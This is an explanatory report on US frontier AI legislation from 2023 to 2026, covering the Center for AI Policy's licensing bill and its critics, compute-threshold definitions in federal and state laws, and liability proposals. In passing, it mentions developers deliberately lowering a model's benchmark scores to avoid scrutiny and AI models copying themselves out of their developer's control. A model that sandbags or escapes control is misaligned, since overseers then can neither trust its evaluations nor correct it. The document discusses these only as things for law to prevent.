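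Jules Robins, another reader whose comments Mowshowitz published, warned that a regulator who looked for large clusters could miss a frontier training run if it became practical to train a model without collecting the chips in one place. A recent Google paper had suggested that this might be possible. Mowshowitz shared the concern but expected distributed training to remain too inefficient for dangerous models for some time.

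Under the bill, a person could get 10 to 25 years in prison for training a model after being refused a permit, knowingly breaking a permit's conditions, lying in an application or ignoring an emergency order. Using or improving a frontier model without a permit was a misdemeanor, with six months to a year in prison. Mowshowitz noticed that this could make it safer for a reckless developer not to apply at all, since training after a refusal was the more serious crime. He also thought that deliberately lowering a model's benchmark score to escape scrutiny, also a misdemeanor, should be a felony. Both problems look fixable with a small amendment.

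The emergency powers went furthest. By Mowshowitz's account, the president could declare an emergency of up to a year over an AI-related national security risk, and only an act of Congress could extend it. During it, the government could suspend permits, demand safety precautions, limit access to hardware, seize model weights or stop frontier AI work everywhere. It could also take other steps consistent with the law that the agency's head thought necessary to counter an imminent major security risk.

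In *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe complained that a critic had said these powers would last six months, when they would lapse after two months without presidential approval. This can be consistent with Mowshowitz's figure of a year if the agency could act first and the president had to confirm its decision within two months. Even so, two months is a long time for an unelected official to be able to halt a company's main business.

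Mowshowitz dislikes states of emergency but defended these provisions. He argued that it would be absurd for a president who believed an AI system was an imminent threat to national security to wait for Congress, and that the president would probably act with or without legal authority. That is a decent reason to write some emergency power into law, but it doesn't show that the power has to include a general moratorium on frontier AI for up to a year.

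### Objections to the bill

Some objections predated the bill. In the comments on the August 2023 launch post, 1a3orn complained that groups like the center mentioned the side effects of their policies mostly to play them down. Another commenter, Raemon, accepted the case for a regulator with broad powers but thought it would need an exceptionally knowledgeable person in charge, and that such people would probably hate the job. The finished bill made Raemon's worry harder to answer because it gave officials so much discretion. Robins liked the bill overall but made the same point, that it relied on top officials embracing its purpose. He approved of one unusual safeguard, which gave a second official in the agency legal standing to challenge its head for not being cautious enough.

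The harshest critics thought the bill's purpose was wrong. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called it an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint is the legal term for government stopping speech before it happens. Mowshowitz replied, more or less, that Cato says this about everything. That may be a reason not to panic, but it doesn't answer the legal question, which no lawyer in his account worked through. The answer would probably depend on whether courts treat a model's weights or its output as speech.

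Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. He objected especially to the section on how the agency would make rules. Three of its clauses drew most of the argument:

- Federal agencies usually have to wait 60 days before a major rule takes effect, so that Congress has time to reject it. The new agency could skip the wait if it found that delay would prevent it from reducing a major security risk. Congress could still reject the rule afterwards.
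- When Congress rejects a rule, the agency may not issue one that is substantially the same. Under the bill, a rule would count as different if it changed one important threshold or consequence by at least 20%. If Congress had rejected a rule with a fine of $1 million, the agency could have tried again with $1.2 million.
- If the agency made a definition or scoring criterion stricter, a court could set that rule aside only if the agency had exceeded its authority or there was clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk.

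Mowshowitz thought the first clause was reasonable and didn't love the third. He agreed with Chilson about the second, called it "clearly shenanigans" and wanted it out of the bill.

Neither of them made much of the fact that two provisions together would have made the law easier to tighten than to loosen. The protection against courts applied only to rules that became stricter. The bill also required the agency to review its high-concern thresholds every September and correct any that were inadequate, and Mowshowitz noted that the agency should have had to correct unnecessary ones as well. People who expect AI to become more dangerous each year would see this as sensible, but a legislator who was unsure about the danger could see it as a trap.

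The severability clause also gave opponents an easy quotation. Under a normal severability clause, courts keep the rest of a law if they strike down one part. Under this one, they would instead amend the unconstitutional part so that it still reduced major security risks as far as the Constitution allowed. Matt Mittelsteadt, another critic, took it to mean that AI was too frightening for the Constitution to apply. Mowshowitz was alarmed at first but came to like the clause because it would carry out Congress's intent, though he conceded that US law doesn't let courts do this by default.

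Chilson repeated his attack in the Reason article *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*. He presented the bill as the work of "doomsayers" within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with each dollar. Green-Lowe called the article deeply misleading, but two of his corrections are weaker than they sound.

Green-Lowe wrote that the bill explicitly exempted harmless systems such as weather models. Mowshowitz read the bill as putting weather forecasting on the list for the fast-track form. That form is only two pages long, but a company that has to submit it is not exempt. Green-Lowe may have been thinking of another clause, or he may have meant that most weather models would fall below the high-concern tier anyway.

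He also denied that the bill would force open-source projects to track their users, but his evidence was that they would pay no application fees and that regulators had to apply the safety rules to them fairly, neither of which concerns tracking. The deployment rubric included a plan for tracing how people use a model, which a developer can't do if anyone can download the weights. Mowshowitz, who supports such rules, calculated that an open model would fail five of the eight deployment considerations. The bill told judges not to reject open models automatically, but he couldn't see how one in the high-concern tier could pass. He regarded this as an honest consequence of taking the danger seriously. Chilson therefore described the effect on the largest open models more accurately than Green-Lowe did, although "all" projects was an exaggeration.

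Another critic, Jeremiah Johnson, dismissed the bill as incompetent. Mowshowitz tested this by giving it to an acquaintance who works on political causes unrelated to AI, without sharing his own opinion. The acquaintance found it professionally drafted and "a very good v1", but thought that creating a new agency was a serious mistake, because an existing one could start sooner and would already have managers and enforcement staff. One anonymous reader is weak evidence of the bill's quality. But the objection was about how to make such a law work, and it came from someone with no stake in the argument over AI risk. The center could have used this kind of advice in 2023, when it had no government affairs director.

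Mowshowitz thought the model bill was serious and thoughtful, but that it went too far in several places and left too much for the agency to settle. He was pleased mainly that it existed, because people could now argue about particular clauses. The bill came almost a year after Altman's testimony.

### The 2025 version and bills in Congress

The center published a rewritten bill, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025. Several of the changes it announced respond to criticisms of the first version, though the center didn't present them that way (Center for AI Policy, 2025).

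The new bill exempted narrow AI systems and developers who spent less than $1 billion on training. These exemptions protected most of the small companies and academics who had worried about the earlier drafts. Independent auditors would examine a frontier model and certify that it had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. The federal office, now called the Frontier AI Administration, would review the audit and could demand more safeguards before issuing a deployment permit. The announcement lists permits only for deployment, so the center may have dropped the separate permit for training.

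Under the 2024 bill, a government panel would have scored each application with help from evaluators. In the new version, private auditors would do most of the examination before the application reached the government. This could ease the staffing problem that the 60-day deadline had exposed, but it would also create a risk that auditors would go easy on the companies they examine.

Data centers would have to meet minimum standards for physical security, cybersecurity and checks on their customers. The draft kept the emergency powers and included compensation for innocent parties. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) page offered a cost estimate and a policy brief alongside the text. The estimate made the package more useful because a congressional office considering a new federal agency is bound to ask what it would cost.

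The Center for AI Policy knew that few offices would want its whole bill. Its undated overview page, *Model Legislation*, described the bill as "relatively ambitious" by the standards of Congress in mid-2025 but close to the minimum needed to protect humanity. The center offered to help members split off a small part or write a compromise, and it promoted three "bite-sized" policies for offices that found the bill too much. It didn't insist on having its name attached.

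By then, senators had written their own bill. In December 2024, Senator Mitt Romney introduced S.5616, the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The bill's findings cite a Senate hearing held 15 months earlier, in September 2023, where witnesses warned that the government might lack the authority to deal with extreme national security risks from frontier models.

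The Commerce office was probably easier to support than the Center for AI Policy's agency. It would have belonged to an existing department, as Mowshowitz's acquaintance had advised. The bill's findings concentrate on terrorists and hostile states, a narrower and more familiar danger than AI systems that escape human control. The U.S. Congress text also states that new requirements should not keep out new entrants who would drive innovation. The center's 2024 bill could have kept them out, because it awarded points for resources and reputation. These differences did not help much, because the sponsors introduced S.5616 in the last weeks of a two-year Congress, when committees had no time to work on it. AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) entry now lists the bill as defunct.

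Parts of the center's approach appear in a later House proposal, the FRONTIER Act. According to *frontier act section by section* (July 2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The act also relies on independent verification organizations, and the head of the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether they were independent of the AI industry. These features resemble the emergency powers and private audits in the center's bills, but such a general resemblance doesn't show that anyone in the House copied the center's text.

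## Compute thresholds: writing a legal definition of frontier AI

A licensing bill must define frontier AI before it can be applied to anyone. In August 2023, the definition was the only part of the Center for AI Policy's draft that outsiders could check against real models, and they soon found a serious mistake in it. In October, the White House published a compute threshold that American legislators have reused ever since.

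### What a definition has to settle

A law could define frontier AI by how dangerous it might be. In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues described frontier models as highly capable foundation models (general models that people can adapt to many tasks) that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety", as quoted in CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*. This definition captures the purpose of the law, but companies can't tell from it whether they need a license.

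CSET also points out that a definition based on risk would eventually include models far behind the state of the art, because a model that is dangerous today will still be dangerous when much better ones exist. A definition limited to the leading models would avoid this, but it would drop dangerous models as soon as competitors overtook them. It is also unclear how to treat powerful models with a single use, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

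When the White House asked for comments on national AI priorities, the AI governance research organization GovAI called for rules specific to frontier models. It conceded in its response, *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, that defining their scope "is challenging".

Most drafters define frontier AI by the amount of computation used to train a model, which Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* calls the most common legal test. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, explains the test's appeal. Models tend to become more capable as developers use more computation to train them, and a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. That early estimate is important for a law that requires permission to train, since nobody can test a model before it exists.

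According to the paper, the main problem with compute thresholds is that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. A developer who finds a more efficient training method can build a dangerous model using less compute than the threshold.

Even computation needs a careful definition. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by a Washington think tank, describes FLOPs as operations "per second". That is the usual measure of a computer's speed, but the laws count the total operations used in training. A statute that mistakenly set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations per second would cover nobody, because that is about a million times faster than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips working together.

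A drafter then has to decide which operations count toward the threshold. Developers run experiments that fail, train models to produce data for other models, and keep adjusting a model after its main training run. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) found only two sets of openly available guidelines on what to include. The first came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of the large AI companies, in 2024, so lawmakers would have struggled to find an accounting standard to adopt in 2023.

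Someone also has to be able to change the compute threshold. *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023), a short explainer also for the Institute for Law & AI, sets out the options under US federal law. Congress can define the term itself, which only Congress can then amend. It can also write a broad definition and let an agency fill in the details, as it did in the pesticide statute, which lets the agency's administrator declare an organism to be a "pest".

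An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and take comments on it. The agency estimates in the explainer of how long this takes range from six months to more than four years, with an average of 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation and 3.5 at the Food and Drug Administration. In October 2023, Thomas Larsen, the Center for AI Policy's executive director, told a federal advisory committee that the computation used to train advanced systems was growing about 4.2-fold per year. At that rate, the largest training runs would grow almost ninefold during an average Department of Transportation rulemaking and about 150-fold during an average Food and Drug Administration one.

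Congress can speed this up by setting a schedule for updates or letting the agency issue a rule first and take comments afterwards. Agencies can also skip the usual steps for "good cause". One agency did so for decades to set weekly limits on the volume of farm produce, because it couldn't predict the weather and the market a month ahead. A statute can also adopt future versions of an outside standard automatically, as the legal definition of "drug" does with the United States Pharmacopoeia. An ordinary regulation has to name a particular version.

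Delegating too much to an agency is legally risky because courts may reject its claim to power over a question of great economic or political significance unless Congress clearly granted that power. A bill that only directed an agency to regulate "frontier AI" would invite a legal challenge. Setting an initial compute threshold and clearly authorizing the agency to change it would reduce that risk.

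The explainer is dated August 2023 in its heading and August 2024 in its suggested citation. The earlier date is probably right for the text. Van Arsdale and Frazier discuss legal challenges to agency definitions but don't mention the Supreme Court's June 2024 decision that courts should no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes. They also leave out Executive Order 14110, which contained the best-known American definition by 2024. The institute's later paper covers both. If so, a congressional office could have read a good guide to writing the clause in August 2023, although the guide didn't supply the clause itself.

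The last problem is how to treat fine-tuned copies. Thousands of people may adapt an openly released model, usually with a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original. If the law covers every copy of a covered model, hobbyists need licenses, but if it exempts all copies, a company could avoid the law by starting with someone else's model and training it much further.

### The August 2023 criteria

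The Center for AI Policy's definition of frontier AI used several measures. Readers of its announcement on LessWrong discussed thresholds for a model's score on a standard test, its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the cost of training it and the amount of training data. According to a commenter called Bleys, a model that exceeded any one of the thresholds counted as frontier AI.

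Two of the numbers are certain, because Larsen defended them in the Center for AI Policy's comment thread. One was a score of 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. The other was training on 1 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. The parameter limit is less clear, since Larsen mentioned a "70B threshold" and Bleys wrote about models above 80 billion parameters. Bleys also thought $10 million was a reasonable cost limit, but it is unclear whether that was the center's figure.

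The announcement itself doesn't settle these points. A stored copy of Larsen (2023), *Introducing the Center for AI Policy (& we're hiring!)*, dated 28 August, has no numbers and refers readers to the center's website for details. The center later changed "We have proposed legislation" in the announcement to "Our proposed legislation would". The earlier phrase could mean that the center had a draft or that it had already put one to lawmakers. One commenter was surprised by how "short and direct" the website's page on a "Responsible AI Act" was, so the public could apparently read a summary of the proposal that August but not a full bill.

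1a3orn asked how the center had chosen 70%. Larsen replied that the best open model, Meta's Llama 2, scored 68.9%. He thought regulating anything weaker would be pointless because people could just use Llama 2 instead. He feared that if governments restricted AI development, someone might still build a dangerous system on top of the best open model, so he wanted a regulator to be able to stop open models from improving further. He agreed that probably no existing model could cause a catastrophe. The definition covered all the models the agency could reject, and he expected it to reject far fewer.

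This is a coherent reason for a low limit, but it's hard to reconcile with the center's claim that its rules would leave the vast majority of AI developers alone. Bleys pointed out that dozens of fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 already scored above 70%. Scores also depend on how the examiner words the questions. With careful prompting and corrections to the test, GPT-4 had reached 89%. 1a3orn thought that an agency with thousands of harmless models to review would either approve everything without looking or become a nuisance that everyone wanted to abolish.

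The data limit was worse because it ignored the size of the model, so a small model trained on a lot of data counted the same as a huge one. Open-source developers had good reason to build small models and train them for a long time, because small models are cheap to run. Commenters listed Llama, MPT, Falcon, RedPajama, OpenLlama, Qwen and StarCoder as open model families trained on at least 1 trillion tokens.

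Not every objection was sound. One commenter thought the image generator Stable Diffusion was within a factor of ten of the data limit, because its developers trained it on 2 billion pictures with captions of just under 20 tokens. Those captions total less than 40 billion tokens, which is less than 4% of the limit. The gap would be smaller if the count included the pictures themselves or repeated passes through the same captions, so a legal definition would have had to say whether to count them.

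Larsen dropped the data limit "for now" in the same thread. He also promised to exempt existing open models and said the center planned to move to tiers, with reporting but no license required for lower-tier systems. He changed the claim about who would be affected to "only a few technical labs" and "people working with their models". Critics replied that many thousands of people worked with those models.

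These replies indicate that the center's draft already had a fast-track exemption for models that met the definition but were clearly safe, which also appears in the March 2024 bill. The draft did not yet have the four tiers, so the center must have rebuilt a central part of the bill over the following months. If a congressional office had introduced the August version, its bill would have contained a definition that the center was about to replace.

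In Larsen's (2023) comment to the advisory committee, dated 18 October, the center asked for a license requirement for developing or deploying "a new frontier AI model" but gave no numerical definition. Leaving it out was reasonable in a short comment to advisers who couldn't pass laws, but it made the comment less specific than a blog thread from August.

Commenters suggested several replacements. One was to cover any organization whose total budget for AI computation exceeded $100 million, which would have included all the big laboratories without anyone having to classify models. Bleys suggested covering models within some percentage of the best current performance, with an agency setting the percentage every year.

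Another commenter proposed counting "effective" computation, which adjusts for better training methods. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP using 2023 methods is dangerous, and methods become twice as efficient every year. After ten years they are about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as efficient, so 10²⁴ FLOP is enough to train an equally dangerous model. Anyone who thinks models that strong are dangerous therefore has to accept a law that eventually covers many developers. The commenter thought the center should have admitted this.

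### Llama 2 under each definition

The model at the center of that argument, the largest version of Llama 2, is a useful test case. It has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens. A standard approximation for the training computation of such a model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 comes from the way training works. To process one token, the computer does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For Llama 2, this gives 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²), or about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP.

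Meta reported about 1.7 million chip-hours of training for this version. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the training would have cost about $3.4 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

| Criterion | Limit | Llama 2 70B | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy: test score | 70% on MMLU | 68.9% | No, by about one point |
| Center for AI Policy: training data | 1 trillion tokens | 2 trillion | Yes, until the center dropped this limit |
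| Center for AI Policy: parameters | 70 or 80 billion | 70 billion | Only if the limit was 70 billion and included models exactly that size |
| Center for AI Policy: training cost | Possibly $10 million | About $3.4 million | Probably not |
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | 8.4 × 10²³ | No, about 119 times too small |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | 8.4 × 10²³ | No, about 12 times too small |

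Without the data limit, the original model would probably fall outside the August definition. Fine-tuning a copy on 100 million tokens would take about 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/20,000 of the original computation. If that raised its score by two points, the copy would count as frontier AI under the August definition. Both models would be far below the executive order's threshold.

The August definition was therefore much stricter than either government's. Someone who feared that the next few generations of open models could be catastrophic would have wanted that strictness. But a legislator who wanted to avoid a fight with the whole open-source community would have found the later thresholds easier to support.

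### The White House and EU numbers

Executive Order 14110 defined a "dual-use foundation model" in two ways. The first definition covered models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. The Commerce Department was to turn this into technical conditions and update them regularly. Until it did, the second definition applied, and companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A model trained mainly on biological sequences with as much computation as Llama 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold.

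The EU reached a provisional agreement on its AI Act in early December 2023, with a special category for the most capable general-purpose models, according to Lawfare. Under the act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to belong in that category. The European Commission can change this threshold, and can add models below it because of their abilities, number of users or other features. The executive order's interim rule, by contrast, used computation as the only test for a general-purpose model.

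The American threshold was ten times the European one. At the growth rate Larsen cited, the compute used in the largest training runs grows by that much in about 19 months. The choice of threshold mattered most for models that already existed. The research institute Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which put it above the European threshold and below the American one. The White House was asking for reports on the next generation of models, while the EU also covered the best model of the day.

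The executive order doesn't explain the choice of 10²⁶, so its text can't show whether AI safety researchers supplied the number. They had been promoting the general idea, as Muehlhauser did in April 2023 with his $1 billion threshold. At Llama 2's estimated rate of about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, that sum would have bought about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is within a factor of three of the order's threshold. Two groups looking for a round number somewhat above GPT-4's training compute could easily have come this close independently, so the match is weak evidence of influence.

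There is stronger evidence that safety groups wanted the EU's AI Act to include a category for frontier AI than that they chose its compute threshold. The Future of Life Institute had lobbied in Brussels for the act to cover general-purpose models.

### SB 1047

The version of California's SB 1047 that the state senate passed in May 2024 defined a "covered model" partly as one trained "using a quantity of computing power greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". The White House executive order of 30 October 2023 has the same phrase, so whoever wrote this clause almost certainly worked from the order and wrote the clause after that date.

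Work on the general policy had begun by September 2023 with SB 294, which had no compute threshold. But SB 1047's main definition probably dates from the three months between the executive order and the bill's introduction in February 2024.

Wiener's office had outside help with SB 1047. The bill's official sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the center's advocacy arm), Encode Justice and Economic Security Project Action. In California, a sponsor is an outside group that promotes a bill and often helps to write it. Sponsorship doesn't show who wrote which clause, but it makes SB 1047 the clearest case of an AI safety organization backing complete statutory text in a legislature. The bill was introduced in Sacramento rather than Washington, about nine months after Altman's Senate testimony.

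The definition changed a good deal before the final vote. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reports that the May version covered a model if it passed the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold, or if its developer used enough computation to expect performance similar to that of a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024.

The second test made the law stricter as training methods improved. If efficiency doubles every year, a developer can match a 2024 model of 10²⁶ FLOP with 5 × 10²⁵ in 2025 and about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2027. By then, the California law's effective threshold would have fallen almost to the European one without an amendment.

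Companies and others objected that the bill would stifle innovation, and the state assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version dropped the performance test. To be covered, a model had to pass the 10²⁶ threshold and cost more than $100 million to train, at average cloud prices "reasonably" assessed by the developer.

The new condition made no difference at first, because a training run of that size already cost more than $100 million, but it would have loosened the law as chips became cheaper. Once 10²⁶ FLOP cost $50 million, developers could have used twice as much computation before the law covered them. The May version was meant to avoid missing dangerous models that were cheap to train, while the final version was meant to avoid burdening small companies as training became cheaper. Both concerns are reasonable, but the two thresholds would have moved in opposite directions over time,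 so a legislator who voted for both versions supported conflicting approaches.

The final bill also let California's Government Operations Agency set new computation thresholds from 2027, with the old ones staying in force if it didn't act. This followed the pattern in Van Arsdale and Frazier's explainer, in which the legislature picks a starting number and an agency keeps it current. But the agency couldn't change the $100 million condition. At Llama 2's price, $100 million bought about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so lowering the threshold below that would have had no effect. As prices fell, $100 million would have bought more computation, leaving the agency less room to lower the threshold usefully.

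Under a separate rule, a fine-tuned version counted as a new covered model only if it started from a covered model and its developer used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million to adapt it. The hobbyist with 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would have been below the compute threshold by a factor of about 700,000. The rule addressed one of the main complaints about the Center for AI Policy's draft, which LessWrong readers had made a year earlier.

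The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August 2024, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. This is an argument against defining frontier AI by computation and cost at all, though the assembly had added the cost condition to answer critics who thought the bill covered too much. It may not have been his only reason for the veto, since parts of the technology industry had lobbied hard against the bill.

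### The state laws after SB 1047

Newsom turned to a group of academics and policy experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out as a draft in March 2025 and in final form on 17 June. Markus Anderljung and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who had supported SB 1047, both reviewed the draft. Staff of the Institute for Law & AI also sent comments (LawAI, 2025). By then, safety researchers had a regular way to contribute to the state's lawmaking, which few had had in the spring of 2023.

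Wiener put the main rules into SB 53 in July 2025, after the final report. The law kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped the $100 million training-cost threshold. Instead, it gives the most duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. Computation used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a developer improves a model by rewarding good answers, counts toward the 10²⁶ threshold. A state department will recommend changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them, so the definitions are harder to update than they would have been under SB 1047.

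The revenue test partly follows Carnegie Endowment (2025), which argued for regulating large developers rather than particular models. Revenue is easy to measure, and a rich company can't escape the test by training a slightly smaller model. But a well-funded newcomer with hardly any sales would fall below the revenue threshold. SB 53 still covers such a company if it exceeds the compute threshold, but imposes fewer duties on it.

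*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued that companies were turning from ever larger initial training runs to "reasoning", in which a model does more computation while answering a question. Because SB 53 includes reinforcement learning, it counts the computation used to train a model to reason, but not the computation the finished model uses to answer questions. Two models with the same legal total can therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

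The law also places lighter duties on fewer parties than SB 1047 would have. SB 1047 would have placed duties on developers, companies that rent out computing power, and auditors, whereas SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to developers, according to CSIS. The two newer laws differ on details such as the deadline for reporting a serious incident, which is 72 hours in New York and depends on the incident's severity in California.

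New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a definition closer to the final SB 1047, requiring more than 10²⁶ FLOP and more than $100 million in computing costs. The act also covered distilled copies of frontier models, which are cheaper models trained to imitate larger ones, if the copying cost more than $5 million. A rule about fine-tuning would miss these copies because they are technically new models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers on amendments that would bring it closer to California's SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's April 2026 article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

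In 2026, Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315, which restored outside audits, an idea California had dropped. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised a federal draft for having stronger audit rules than the Illinois bill. The governor had not yet signed SB 315 when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared it with the other state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* lists Illinois among three states that "have passed" frontier AI laws, which could mean either that the legislature approved the bill or that it was signed into law.

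The federal draft is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in June 2026. Its transparency rules are similar to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Its definition of "frontier developer" includes a revenue threshold, whereas California uses revenue only to identify the larger developers. For three years, it would also block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, which could suspend much of the state legislation its transparency rules came from.

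President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, before any of these state laws passed. California's test is still the 10²⁶ threshold that the order introduced as a stopgap.

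## Liability: which rules were written down, and when

A liability law can work without a compute threshold, a new agency or a budget, because American courts already decide who pays for injuries. Two senators introduced a liability bill within a month of Altman's May 2023 testimony, but it only removed a possible defense. The AI safety organizations that wanted strict liability don't seem to have published any statutory text for it before March 2024.

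### What courts already do

Someone injured by an AI system can already sue for negligence. She has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and caused her injury by failing to take reasonable care. Courts judge reasonable care partly from precedent and expert opinion, as Lawfare explains. They often treat the breach of a safety statute as powerful evidence of negligence, and they also give a lot of weight to a failure to follow industry standards. In 2023, frontier AI had no federal safety statute and few agreed standards, so a plaintiff would have depended heavily on expert witnesses.

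She could also try product liability, which makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products. But courts have never settled whether software is a product. Even if it is, most claims about AI would concern its design, and the rules on design changed in 1998, according to *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional. That year, an influential guide for judges recommended weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Classifying AI as a product would therefore help victims less than it might seem.

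Because these rules exist, a drafter can change one part and leave the rest to the courts. A single sentence can remove a defense or the need to prove carelessness. Injury law is also mostly state law, so a state legislature can act without waiting for Congress. But courts act only after somebody is hurt, and winning a lawsuit is of little use if the defendant can't pay.

### The Section 230 bill of June 2023

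Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act on 14 June 2023. The bill, *S. 1993* (U.S. Senate, 2023), would add two short passages to Section 230. Under the first, the section would no longer "impair or limit any claim" against an online service over conduct that "involves the use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". The second defines generative AI. Lenhart (2023), in *Federal Legislative Proposals Pertaining to Generative AI (118th)*, knew of no earlier proposal to limit Section 230 that focused on AI in this way.

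The Hawley-Blumenthal bill was finished statutory text, but it did less than its sponsors suggested. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Consumers* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2023) said the bill would "empower Americans harmed by generative AI models to sue". The text creates no new right to sue, so a victim would still have had to bring and win an existing claim, such as negligence. Blumenthal described the bill as a first step.

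The bill was short, but its definition still had problems. The R Street Institute and other signatories of a coalition letter objected that it was broad enough to cover autocomplete and perhaps spellcheckers. It could also be too narrow, because it describes a system that can generate "novel text, video, images, audio, and other media". A lawyer for a company whose chatbot only writes text might argue that the "and" excludes the chatbot.

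The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee, although the bill's sponsors led a Judiciary subcommittee. On 13 December, Hawley asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz objected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hawley’s attempt to revoke Section 230 protections for AI blocked by Cruz* (2023). LegiScan now lists the bill as dead.

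### The Institute for Law & AI's recommendations

The Institute for Law & AI offered senators a much broader plan on 8 November 2023, when its head of strategy, Mackenzie Arnold, spoke at Schumer's forum on privacy and liability. Arnold (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, recommended holding developers and some deployers (companies that put a model to use) strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

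The reason for making developers pay for other people's crimes is that ordinary liability doesn't deter someone who already knows he is breaking the law, and small criminal groups can't compensate their victims. Developers have more money and more control over who can use a powerful model. Arnold pointed out that Congress had already created strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals into the environment.

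The statement also recommended strict liability for harm from models that act without human oversight, for example by copying themselves out of their developer's control. Under its proposals, victims could collect the full amount from any responsible company, which could then seek contributions from the others. It urged Congress to limit contracts that let powerful developers pass their liability to smaller firms, and to make clear that AI systems are products and that Section 230 doesn't protect generative AI.

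Arnold was more tentative about published model weights. If developers had to pay for the misuse of stolen weights but not of published ones, they could avoid liability by publishing all their weights. Arnold suggested either letting developers apply for protection from liability or limiting the rule to the largest companies, but didn't choose between them.

On the four-level scale, this was a framework with a few well-developed parts. It contained no statutory wording and left a drafter several questions:

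- Which facilities count as critical infrastructure, and does a failed attack count?
- Which developers and deployers are liable?
- How much must a model have contributed to an attack?
- Is there a limit on damages?

The chemical statute would have given congressional lawyers a model for some of the answers. But the senators received the recommendations almost six months after Altman testified, and five weeks before Cruz blocked the much simpler Section 230 bill.

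### Weil's paper and the 2024 model bill

Gabriel Weil, a law professor on the Center for AI Policy's board, published *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in January 2024. He argued that courts should treat training and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a category that carries strict liability and already covers blasting with explosives. Judges could extend the category to AI without a statute.

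Strict liability alone does little about the worst disasters, since no company can pay for a loss much larger than its assets. Weil's solution was to add punitive damages in smaller cases that involve the same kind of danger. In simplified form, the extra damages would be

D = q × L / p

where p is the probability of the smaller accident, q the probability of the disaster and L the loss it would cause. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $40 million accident and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The disaster's expected cost is $10 million, which the company can mostly ignore because it could never pay the full loss. To make the company take that $10 million into account, a court would have to add $10 billion in damages after the smaller accident.

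That award would be 250 times the actual loss. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, so appeals courts might not uphold the largest awards under this formula. Courts would also need credible estimates of q, and experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude.

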